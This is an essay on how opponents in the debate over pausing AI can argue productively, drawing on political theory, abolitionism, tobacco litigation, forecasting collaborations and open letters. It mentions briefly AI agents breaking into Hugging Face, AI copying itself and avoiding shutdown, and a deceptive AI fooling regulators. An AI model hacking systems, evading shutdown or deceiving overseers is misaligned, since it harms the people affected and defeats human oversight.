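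People in the AI debate need to draw Mouffe's line between legitimate opponents and enemies less often than their language suggests. Anyone who throws a firebomb crosses it. Accelerationists who would welcome AI systems replacing humanity hold a view that horrifies most people, but Mouffe's test gives no reason to silence them as long as they rely on speech and votes.

### Civility between people who despise each other

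Maryland's Toleration Act of 1649 prohibited 17 insulting names, including "Puritan" and "popish priest", along with any other religious term used as a reproach. In *Mere Civility* (The Immanent Frame, 2017), a piece introducing her book of the same name, the political theorist Teresa Bejan says that prosecuting incivility was hard to distinguish from persecution, as Catholics and Quakers soon discovered.

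Bejan compares three seventeenth-century ideas of civility. Thomas Hobbes wanted the ruler to regulate speech so that people would avoid disagreeable subjects. John Locke wanted people to disagree sincerely and respectfully, and would not tolerate Catholics or atheists. Roger Williams, who founded Rhode Island, asked for much less. His "mere civility" assumed that people would feel contempt for each other's beliefs, and he would tolerate their rudeness too. He could therefore include everyone Locke left out.

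Williams also practised mere civility. In 1672, when he was about 70, he rowed all day to Newport to debate Quakers, whose teaching he considered false and dangerous. They interrupted him repeatedly. In the AI debate, mere civility would allow Hendrycks and Andreessen to think each other's positions contemptible, say so, and still turn up to the next debate.

The most serious objection to any demand for civility is that it protects the powerful, who can call whatever threatens them rude and then ignore a complaint because of its tone. Conservatives as well as the left make this objection. Jim Leach, who chaired the federal National Endowment for the Humanities under Obama, contrasted civil people who respect diversity with those who wage "cultural wars". Claremont Review of Books criticises him for this contrast, which made one side of a political dispute uncivil by definition. Sam Altman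 made a similar mistake when he appeared to blame the firebombing partly on an investigative article about him, though he soon said he regretted his words.

Bejan accepts that talk of civility always excludes somebody. But she replies that societies can't do without such rules, so people should work out which ones suppress dissent and which are indispensable. Mere civility does well on this measure because it requires so little, and because it involves putting up with rudeness more than punishing it. Even Williams didn't always put up with rudeness. After the Newport debate, he wrote that moderate punishment for some of the Quakers' incivilities would not be persecution. One small colony is also weak evidence that mutual contempt is a stable basis for politics.

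A rule of civility is easier to defend if it binds powerful people first. A president who calls his critics traitors can have them investigated, which is more serious than the embarrassment a resigning researcher can cause by calling his employers reckless.

### Conflicts, mistakes and hidden motives

*Conflict Vs. Mistake*, a 2018 post by Scott Alexander on his blog Slate Star Codex, is popular with people who argue about AI. It describes two ways of seeing politics. Mistake theorists think of citizens as doctors arguing over how to treat a patient. Everyone wants the patient to recover, so debate is essential and an opponent is someone with the wrong diagnosis. Conflict theorists see politics as a war between groups with opposed interests. They expect debate to achieve little, as when an employee asks the boss for a raise.

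Alexander says he is massively oversimplifying. He had long treated conflict theory as an elementary error, and he wrote the essay partly to admit that this was unfair. He still thought mistake theory was probably more useful in general, but was less sure than before.

In Slate Star Codex's *Highlights From The Comments On Conflict Vs. Mistake* (2018), one reader objects that conflict theory is correct when a powerful interest controls the experts. Another discusses Alexander's example of a hired scientist whose slides claim that helping the poor would make a volcano erupt. This reader says conflict theorists consider the scientist a shill but think the people who believe the slides are mistaken and could be persuaded by reason. So even a conflict theorist has reason to argue, as long as other people are listening. A commenter on the original essay argued that exposing the shill isn't enough,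 because the volcano might really erupt.

The AI debate involves both a possible mistake and a conflict of interests. Nobody gains from extinction, so if developers are wrong about the risk, their mistake would kill them too. But a company keeps most of the profit from a new model while everyone shares the danger, so its shareholders have a reason to accept more risk than the public would. Better evidence could correct the mistake, but the conflict would remain, and settling it calls for bargaining or a law.

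In the other essay, *Assume Bad Faith* (2023), Zack M. Davis argues that people can do without trust in each other's motives. He defines bad faith as having real reasons that differ from one's apparent ones, which isn't the same as malice. A soldier in uniform who shoots at you is acting in good faith, unless he waved a white flag first. Davis thinks bad faith in this sense is extremely common and that much of it is unconscious.

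His main evidence is how slowly people change their minds. If you think a concert is on Thursday and a friend has just read on the website that it is on Friday, you believe her at once. He infers that when a disagreement lasts for years, at least one person wants something besides the right answer. One commenter replied that honest people may also start from very different assumptions, so the same evidence might not lead them to agree. That objection is a good one in debates about AI, because people disagree about how far the past is a guide.

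Davis thinks most people should, most of the time, answer the argument and treat the speaker's motives as off-topic. His alternative is to discuss motives openly. "You're in bad faith" is too vague to be useful for this, so an accuser should name a specific motive, which lets the other person explain why it isn't the real one. Davis imagines a factory owner and an environmentalist arguing before a regulator about whether a gas makes birds sad. Neither cares about the gas. The owner wants to build on a wetland and the environmentalist wants to stop him, and if they admitted this, they could bargain without distorting the science.

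Another commenter objected that the advice to assume good faith is meant to stop spirals of distrust, in which each side exaggerates the other's faults, and that Davis offers too little to replace it. Someone who expects hidden motives everywhere will find some. Answering only the argument limits this risk, but it works less well when one side controls the evidence, as AI companies do with their unreleased models.

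### Abolitionists and "man-stealers"

American slavery is a hard case for anyone who recommends restraint, because the people being condemned really were doing something monstrous. In December 1833 the American Anti-Slavery Society declared that anyone who held another person in bondage was, according to the Bible, a "man-stealer". Its declaration cited a verse in Exodus that prescribes death for the crime, but it also rejected violence.

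The label was harsh, but abolitionists had an argument for it. Congress had banned the import of slaves from 1808, and in 1820 it made taking part in the foreign slave trade a form of piracy, punishable by death. Abolitionists asked how it could be lawful to own a man's children if it was a crime to seize him in Africa. Slaveholders replied that they had bought or inherited their slaves legally, and abolitionists answered that a buyer has no right to stolen goods. Both sides appealed to rules about property, so even this profound disagreement had some common ground.

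The argument convinced few slaveholders. James Birney freed his slaves in 1834 and later ran for president as an abolitionist, but most slaveholders defended slavery more fiercely than before. It took a war to end slavery. Abolitionists were also addressing Northerners who owned no slaves, and nobody can say how many of them the harsh language won over or put off.

Defenders of slavery demanded civility to deflect criticism. In 1836 Senator John C. Calhoun of South Carolina urged the Senate not to receive antislavery petitions, saying that they slandered the slave states. The House of Representatives refused to discuss such petitions from 1836 to 1844. The accused ended the argument, and they would have refused a politer petition too. Rawls thinks the abolitionists fulfilled the duty of civility, because their religious doctrine supported basic constitutional values. His version of civility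 is less open to this abuse than Calhoun's because it concerns the reasons people give, not their tone.

Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery, published an open letter to his former owner, Thomas Auld, in 1848. He described what Auld had done to him and his family, and said he would use Auld as a weapon against slavery. But he also wrote that he bore Auld no personal malice and would welcome him under his roof. A year later, he publicly corrected a charge about how Auld had treated Douglass's grandmother. He had also heard that Auld no longer owned slaves, and said he would stop regarding him as an enemy.

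### Tobacco companies that did deceive

By the early 1950s, researchers had strong evidence that smoking causes lung cancer. In January 1954, American tobacco companies claimed in an advertisement in more than 400 newspapers that there was no proof of this, and they promised to fund research. In 1963, the general counsel of one company, Brown & Williamson, wrote in a private memo that nicotine is addictive. In 1994, the heads of seven companies told Congress under oath that they believed nicotine was not addictive.

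Treating the tobacco companies as honest opponents who read the evidence differently did harm. Each request for more research sounded reasonable, but one company called doubt its "product" in an internal document from 1969. Critics who suspected a strategy were right, as the conflict theorists among Alexander's readers would expect.

Yet the argument about cigarettes made progress long before anyone could prove the companies' deceit. The US surgeon general concluded from studies of smokers in 1964 that smoking causes lung cancer. The share of American adults who smoked fell from about 42% in 1965 to about 25% in 1994, when many of the incriminating documents first leaked. This supports Davis's advice to answer the argument first. Researchers could do so because they had data that didn't depend on the companies' cooperation.

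The tobacco companies' documents let prosecutors and private lawyers replace "the industry is evil" with claims about what particular companies knew, when they knew it and what they told the public. In 2006 a federal judge found that the companies had deceived the public for decades. Prosecutors never charged the seven executives with perjury, partly because each had testified about what he believed, and it is much harder to show that a speaker knew a statement was false than to show that it was false.

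### What a harsh label has to do

These cases suggest that a harsh label can be part of an argument if it meets three conditions.

A moral label should include a claim that people can check. This follows from Fogelin's point about "pig-headed" and Davis's about naming a motive. "Man-stealer" meant that someone held a person as property, which was easy to verify. If a label includes no such claim, the accused can't answer it and listeners can only choose a side.

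People should also condemn the act before the person, because evidence about the act usually comes first. Scientists showed that cigarettes kill long before lawyers showed that tobacco executives had lied about it. It is also easier for someone to stop doing something than to stop being wicked. On dishonesty, *Bad intent is a disposition, not a feeling (2017)* argues that people should be free to point out in public when someone's behaviour distorts a discussion, without treating that person as intrinsically bad. Condemning the person can still be fair later, as it was fair to call particular tobacco executives liars once the documents were public.

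Finally, the accuser should say what would make them withdraw the label, as Douglass in effect did. If nothing would, the accused has no reason to reply or change. The table applies the conditions to some of the labels discussed so far. The entries in the last column are suggestions, except in the first row.

| Label | Claim that people can check | What could lead to its withdrawal |
|---|---|---|
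| "Man-stealer" | This man holds other people as property | He frees them |
| "Gambling with our lives" | AI companies knowingly run a serious risk of killing people who haven't agreed to it | The companies stop, or good evidence shows that the risk is tiny |
| "A form of murder" | Slowing AI down causes more deaths than it prevents | Evidence that a pause would save more lives than it costs |
| "Cult" | Members obey a leader and punish dissent | Members who disagree openly and leave without penalty |
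| "Traitor", with nobody named | None until the speaker names someone | Nothing, because nobody can answer for the accused |

A label can meet all three conditions and still be false or cruel. For example, "a form of murder" is based on a serious claim, but it implies an intention to kill that supporters of a pause don't have.

The conditions might also favour the powerful, who often hold the evidence. A smoker in 1965 who suspected the companies of lying couldn't have proved it, because the proof was in their files. But he could still have made his claim checkable by saying what he suspected and which files would settle the matter. Someone who thinks an AI company is hiding alarming test results can likewise name the tests and promise to withdraw the charge if an outside evaluator reads the results and finds nothing hidden. If the company refuses to let anyone look, the charge remains unproven,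 but listeners have more reason to take it seriously.

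## Which ways of arguing about a pause have worked?

People who avoid labels can still argue about AI for years without making progress. Since 2023, people who disagree about AI's dangers have tried an online debate, eight weeks of organised discussion between forecasters, a joint essay and an open letter. Such attempts can succeed by helping participants agree on what they disagree about, changing some of their minds, or leading to a joint text or policy. None has clearly done all three.

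### The pause debate of September 2023

In September 2023 Ben West of the Centre for Effective Altruism hosted a debate on the Effective Altruism Forum about pausing AI. Everyone who took part thought AI was dangerous, but Scott Alexander, who reviewed the debate a month later in *Pause For Thought*, found that they couldn't agree on what a pause was, whether one was possible or whether it would help. He sorted their views into five positions.

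| Position | What would happen | A main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Simple pause | Companies stop for about six months | Chips keep improving, so AI jumps ahead when the pause ends |
| Surgical pause | Leading companies stop just before AI becomes dangerous, for as long as their lead allows | Nobody may know when that is, or how big the lead is |
| Regulatory pause | Companies stop until a regulator is ready to test frontier models | A deceptive AI might fool the regulator |
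| Total stop | Development ends for as long as governments can enforce it | Other countries continue, and training eventually becomes possible on ordinary computers |
| No pause | Development continues at its current speed | Safety researchers get no extra time |

Nobody argued for the simple pause, although many of the participants had signed the Future of Life Institute's letter requesting it. Alexander explains this by calling the letter a compromise that people signed to show support for some other position.

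There was also little debate. Alexander writes that most people "posted their manifesto and went home". The exception was the discussion under an essay by Nora Belrose, who argued that a pause would push research into illegal laboratories and less careful countries. One commenter, Gerald Monroe, thought nuclear weapons showed that a pause was impossible, because many countries had built them. David Manheim, who wanted a regulatory pause, replied that without treaties even more countries would have built them.

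Manheim later said that Monroe had convinced him a full moratorium would be harder to achieve than he had thought, and that Belrose had convinced him most of the disagreement was about predictions rather than values. He was most surprised by how misleading the terms were. He thought many opponents were attacking something that supporters didn't want.

One participant changed his mind about parts of the question, and the debate produced no joint text. People mostly worked out what they had disagreed about after the debate was over. West could have helped by asking each author to state at the start whom their pause would bind, what it would stop and what would end it.

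### Eight weeks between sceptics and worried experts

That spring, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, had run a much more intensive exchange, an adversarial collaboration in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. The institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes 22 participants, 11 "concerned" about AI and 11 "skeptical". The concerned participants were all experts in relevant fields, and nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting events. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the typical concerned participant 31.

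They forecast the chance that by 2100 AI would cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

| Median forecast | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI better than people at over 95% of economically relevant work by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
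| Very bad outcome from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year when AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

Few participants persuaded anyone. Even the fall from 25% to 20% had little to do with the sceptics' arguments. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues write in the full report, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, that six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, three of them because politicians and the public were paying more attention to AI after the release of GPT-4.

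The project did much better at identifying what the two groups disagreed about. Both expected very capable AI this century and thought it could eventually go badly wrong. They disagreed about how soon AI would far surpass people at everything, how often it would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. The institute says each side could summarise the other's arguments well, but a reader of its post noticed that the sceptics' summary left out the concerned group's first point, that survival requires many things to go right.

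Participants also looked for cruxes, meaning questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change people's forecasts. In Rosenberg and colleagues' example of a fairly informative crux, a concerned participant puts the risk at 25% and thinks some reassuring event has a 20% chance of happening. If it happens, she will lower her forecast to 6.2%, and if it doesn't, she will raise it to 29.7%. She has committed to changing her forecast either way, though she can't say in advance in which direction, since the two possibilities, weighted by their likelihood, average out at 25%.

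One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Learning the answer should narrow the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant by only about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. But the institute points out that if one question could settle most of a dispute, people would probably disagree less already. Some popular subjects, such as AI's effect on the economy in the next few years, were weak cruxes.

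The two groups also wanted different evidence. Sceptics distrusted long theoretical arguments but said that real demonstrations of dangerous behaviour would change their views, while the concerned cared more about progress in alignment research. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 resembles the demonstrations the sceptics had in mind, so new forecasts from the same 22 people would be a good test of what they said in 2023.

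These different forecasts affect the case for a pause. If a one-year pause would lead to 3 million deaths, as assumed earlier, it has to lower the risk of extinction by about 0.04 percentage points for the expected lives saved to equal the lives lost. That reduction is about a third of the total risk estimated by the median sceptic, but only about one five-hundredth of the concerned group's estimate. Some sceptics still found their own estimates alarming. One wrote that a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying should lead to the same policy as a 25% chance, because both were "too damn high".

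These results come from 22 people and may not apply to anyone else. Unlike most people who post about "doomers", the participants had agreed to spend weeks listening to their opponents. Open Philanthropy, which funds AI safety work, paid for the project, and its staff helped find the concerned participants.

Adversarial collaborations between scholars in general seem to change minds somewhat more often. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of participants reported that they or their opponent had changed their beliefs, 24% reported no change, and 41% said it was complicated. One explained that the studies had shown when his opponent's intuition was right and when his own was. But scholars can often settle a dispute with an experiment, and no experiment today can show what will happen in 2100.

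### Do people disagree about morals or about what will happen?

A much larger study supports Manheim's impression that the dispute is mostly about predictions. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) analysed 493 episodes of Lex Fridman's podcast, on which many AI researchers and executives have appeared.

They used language models to break each guest's argument into premises of five types: definitions, current facts, forecasts, claims about causes, and values. Two models did each task separately, and a third compared their answers and made the final decision. The models then paired optimistic conclusions with pessimistic ones, checked whether the same person could hold both, and looked for the premises that clashed. Finally, they separated the root disagreements from those that would disappear if another disagreement were settled.

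The computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both consider human extinction unacceptable, but LeCun thinks catastrophic risks from AI are exaggerated, while Yampolskiy thinks permanent control of superintelligence is impossible. They disagree about whether AI will advance gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether people could recover from a serious failure.

| What the two sides disagreed about | Extinction | Jobs | Human relationships |
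|---|---|---|---|
| Causes | 40% | 38% | 42% |
| Forecasts | 26% | 48% | 11% |
| Current facts | 19% | 8% | 7% |
| Values | 11% | 7% | 33% |

About two-thirds of the disagreement over extinction is about causes and forecasts, and only about a ninth is about values. Values matter more in the debate over AI companions, where people disagree about what counts as a real relationship, although that part of the sample was small. The study also found that many apparent opponents don't contradict each other. On jobs, only 37% of the pairs of optimistic and pessimistic conclusions were incompatible, compared with 82% on extinction.

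Koçak and colleagues argue that research and time can narrow a disagreement about causes or forecasts, but a disagreement about values calls for negotiation or for arguments that appeal to the other side's values. They worry that disagreements about causes or forecasts could turn into a conflict of identities and become much harder to resolve.

The findings come from guests on one podcast, who are not a fair sample of people who argue about AI, let alone of voters or members of Congress. In 76% of cases the models had to infer at least one premise that the speaker hadn't stated, and speakers left values unstated more often than anything else. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted arguments and had no reservations about 196, but that check didn't cover how the models classified the disagreements. Two of the three models came from Anthropic and OpenAI, which have a stake in the debate.

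The study is about AI's risks rather than a pause, and a pause raises more questions of value, such as whether a majority may make patients wait for treatment. The study also doesn't examine why guests said what they did, so it can't show whether any of them argued in bad faith.

### Agreeing on a measure for different reasons

Two sides that can't agree on a forecast may still agree on what to do. In 1995 the legal scholar Cass Sunstein called this an incompletely theorised agreement, meaning that people accept a particular decision without agreeing on the principle behind it. The philosopher Jacques Maritain described one such case, in which members of a UNESCO committee with opposed ideologies agreed on a list of human rights on condition that nobody asked them why.

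Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas applied the idea to AI policy in 2021. They argued that people worried about AI's present harms and people worried about its long-term dangers could support many of the same policies, and would lose influence by fighting each other. Three years later, Bristow and colleagues similarly recommended joint work on narrow causes.

Such agreements can break down when somebody has to apply them. On the street with the speed bumps, one resident might vote for a bump because children walk to the school and another because fast cars are noisy. If the school then moves, the first resident may want the bump removed, and the council can't use the vote to decide what to do. A pause has the same weakness, because people who support one for different reasons will want to end it at different times.

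### Eleven points of agreement

Two groups with very different forecasts for AI reached an agreement of this kind in November 2025. Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen had helped to write *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI rapidly becomes superintelligent. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor had written *AI as Normal Technology*, which predicts that AI will spread gradually, as electricity did. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* calls the two sides' biggest disagreement "paradigmatic". The *AI 2027* side expects AI to start improving itself within two to ten years, and expects the results to make the other side's predictions irrelevant.

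Larsen and Kapoor attended a workshop in July 2025 with Nicholas Carlini, a computer scientist. They spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none. Carlini then drafted a statement from his conversations with both sides, and the others rewrote it until they felt it represented their views. The result, Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, lists eleven points.

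Both sides agreed on several forecasts. They thought AI systems might match human experts on most existing tests by 2027 or 2028, yet still fail at booking a flight at the end of 2029. They also agreed that AI would be at least as important as the internet. On policy, both sides wanted independent audits, protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government. They opposed letting current AI systems control critical infrastructure, and thought rapid progress in secret would be dangerous.

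The statement openly sets out what remains in dispute. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to outperform the best AI at many jobs for at least 50 years. The other three's median estimates for when AI will do virtually everything people can do were 2030, 2033 and 2035. Where one side accepted a point only with a reservation, a footnote often explains the reservation. For instance, the *AI 2027* authors think it might eventually make sense to hand important decisions to AI systems, once somebody has shown rigorously that the systems are safe.

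This attempt passes two of the three tests, since the writers agreed on what they disagreed about and published a joint text, but nobody reported being converted. None of the statement's eleven points is about a pause, which is the hardest subject. The statement may have succeeded partly because it mostly covers a short period for which even *AI 2027* predicted fairly ordinary progress.

In *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) hope to turn polarised arguments into concrete strategies in a similar way. They start from two conditions for benefiting from AI: people must keep meaningful agency as they live alongside it, and global security arrangements must keep relations between rivals stable enough to allow this.

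### The letter that laboratories signed

"Pacing the Frontier", the employees' letter of 28 July 2026, brought in far more people. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, described these as tools for slowing down if that ever became necessary. The letter didn't ask anyone to slow down yet, although some opponents described it as if it did.

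The letter had 1,134 signatories on the first day, 267 of them anonymous, according to a copy of the list saved by akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist signed it, and Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed it. But a count that Zvi quotes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* suggests that only about 10% of Anthropic's employees, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's had signed by then.

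Zvi thinks the letter got broad support because it asked for preparation instead of action, said "pace" instead of "pause", and didn't specify how bad the danger was. This allowed people with very different views to sign, as their comments show. One OpenAI employee opposed stopping and looked forward to a galaxy full of artificial superintelligences. Another described a "deadly race" that people had to slow down to survive. A third thought that countries might urgently want an indefinite ban. Dean Ball, also of OpenAI, didn't know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary but thought it negligent to have no plan for one.

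Nate Soares called the letter progress but also "softpedaling". For example, he suspected that the public would take the phrase "emerging risks" to mean AI agents that hack other companies, while many signatories meant the end of humanity. He also thought engineers who disagreed this much about whether a bridge would collapse would close it immediately. Zvi agreed that the vagueness was deliberate but defended it, because a letter that mentioned stopping would have lost many signatures.

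Both have a point. People could agree on the letter's request because it left out what they disagreed about, so it does poorly on the first test. It doesn't specify who would decide to slow development, on what evidence or for how long. Its signatories will have to argue about all of that if the government ever builds the tools, much as the signatories of the 2023 letter turned out to want different pauses.

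It is less clear whether policy followed. On 4 August Gottheimer (2026), a Democratic congressman, endorsed the letter in *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* and called for mandatory rules. A month later, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (New York State Assembly, 2026) described recent behaviour by AI agents as "a warning shot to us all". But both statements cited the hacking incidents, which had alarmed politicians independently of the letter. The accord that Trump signed in September dealt with internal controls and auditors, not with tools for pacing.

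### Asking citizens who haven't taken a side

The people in these attempts had already made up their minds, many of them in public. In a deliberative poll, organisers instead survey a random sample of ordinary citizens, give them balanced information, let them discuss it in small groups and question experts, and then survey them again. In 2019 more than 500 American voters took part in one over a weekend in Texas. Democrats and Republicans moved closer together on most of the proposals that had divided them most sharply, and they felt more warmly towards each other afterwards.

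Similar exercises on AI have covered narrower subjects. In 2023 Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab ran one for Meta on how chatbots should behave, with 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. Participants became somewhat more positive about AI. Meta would have hoped for this shift, so a sceptic would want to see whether an exercise with an independent sponsor produced the same result.

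In Britain in 2019, two citizens' juries of 18 people each spent five days weighing the accuracy of AI systems against their ability to explain their decisions. For diagnosing strokes and matching kidney donors, most jurors preferred accuracy. For recruitment and criminal justice, they cared more about explanations. The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, used the results in its guidance to companies.

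Neither exercise was about a pause, but a similar one could ask people about a six-month halt, a halt until regulators are ready and a permanent ban as separate proposals, after both camps had approved the briefing. It wouldn't make Andreessen and Yudkowsky agree, but it would show what the public thinks after hearing about both extinction and patients who might die waiting, which an ordinary poll can't do.

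### What changes minds in public?

Several well-known people have changed their position on slowing AI, but usually because of events. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) calls Sam Altman a leading supporter of AI acceleration. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, he said it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development". When Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023, he said he had thought AI smarter than people was at least 30 years away until he saw what the new language models could do.

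People with less at stake than Altman have also changed their minds. A commentator named Nick, whom Zvi quotes, used to think that slowing AI would be pointless, like slightly delaying a roller coaster. Then he saw how much AI agents sped up the best safety researchers he knew, and concluded that six extra months had become much more valuable.

Evidence can also make people less worried about the near future. The *AI 2027* forecasters signed the common-ground statement seven months after publishing their scenario. By then, their median dates for the most capable AI had moved two to four years later, which they attributed to events and to improvements in their forecasting model.

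These examples are a biased sample, since people who never change their minds don't make announcements about it. But they fit what participants said in the adversarial collaboration. Sceptics there said demonstrations would persuade them more than theory would, and participants said they would learn a lot from whether their own peers had changed their minds by 2030. Someone who publicly changes their mind may therefore influence people who would ignore the same argument from an opponent, which is what Bristow and colleagues expect "surprising validators" to do.

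### A worked example

Suppose Ruth supports a pause and Colin opposes one. If Ruth says AI companies are gambling with everyone's lives and Colin replies that she would hand the future to China, they could keep trading accusations without settling their disagreement.

The debate of 2023 suggests that Ruth and Colin should first settle what she is proposing. She wants American companies to stop training more capable models for one year, and would like China to do the same. Colin realises that he has been attacking a permanent worldwide ban. Each then summarises the other's case, and the other corrects the summary. The forecasters' experience suggests that this won't change either of their minds, but it should reveal anything they have missed.

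Next, they estimate the chance of extinction under different conditions, because their disagreement is probably about causes and forecasts.

| | Ruth's estimate | Colin's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| No pause | 10% | 1% |
| One-year pause in the United States only | 9.5% | 1.2% |
| One-year pause that includes China | 9% | 0.9% |

Colin and Ruth both accept that a one-year pause would cause 3 million deaths by delaying treatments. By Colin's estimate, if the United States paused alone, about 16 million more people would die on average, because a less careful Chinese company might take the lead. But a pause that included China would save about 8 million lives, more than would be lost to the delays, so he supports a joint pause if somebody can verify it. Although his and Ruth's estimates of the danger differ tenfold, their main disagreement is about what would happen if the United States paused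 alone.

They can now look for evidence about that, such as how far Chinese models are behind American ones. Ruth agrees to give up on an American-only pause if outside testers find next June that the gap is less than six months. Colin agrees to stop saying that such a pause would hand China the lead if the testers find that the gap is more than 18 months. They write this down so neither can later claim to have meant something else. If the gap is a year, they will have to look for another crux.

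In the meantime, Ruth and Colin can sign a joint request for technology to verify who is training large models. Ruth wants the technology so that a pause can happen, and Colin wants it so that China can't cheat. The request should say that they disagree about whether to pause without China, to avoid the main weakness of "Pacing the Frontier". It could also include an expiry date for any monitoring, in case Colin worries about government power.

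If Ruth learns that Colin owns shares in a chip company, she can reasonably ask him to disclose this in the joint text, but the shares don't affect the arithmetic. At the end of the evening, Ruth will probably still put the risk at 10% and Colin at 1%.
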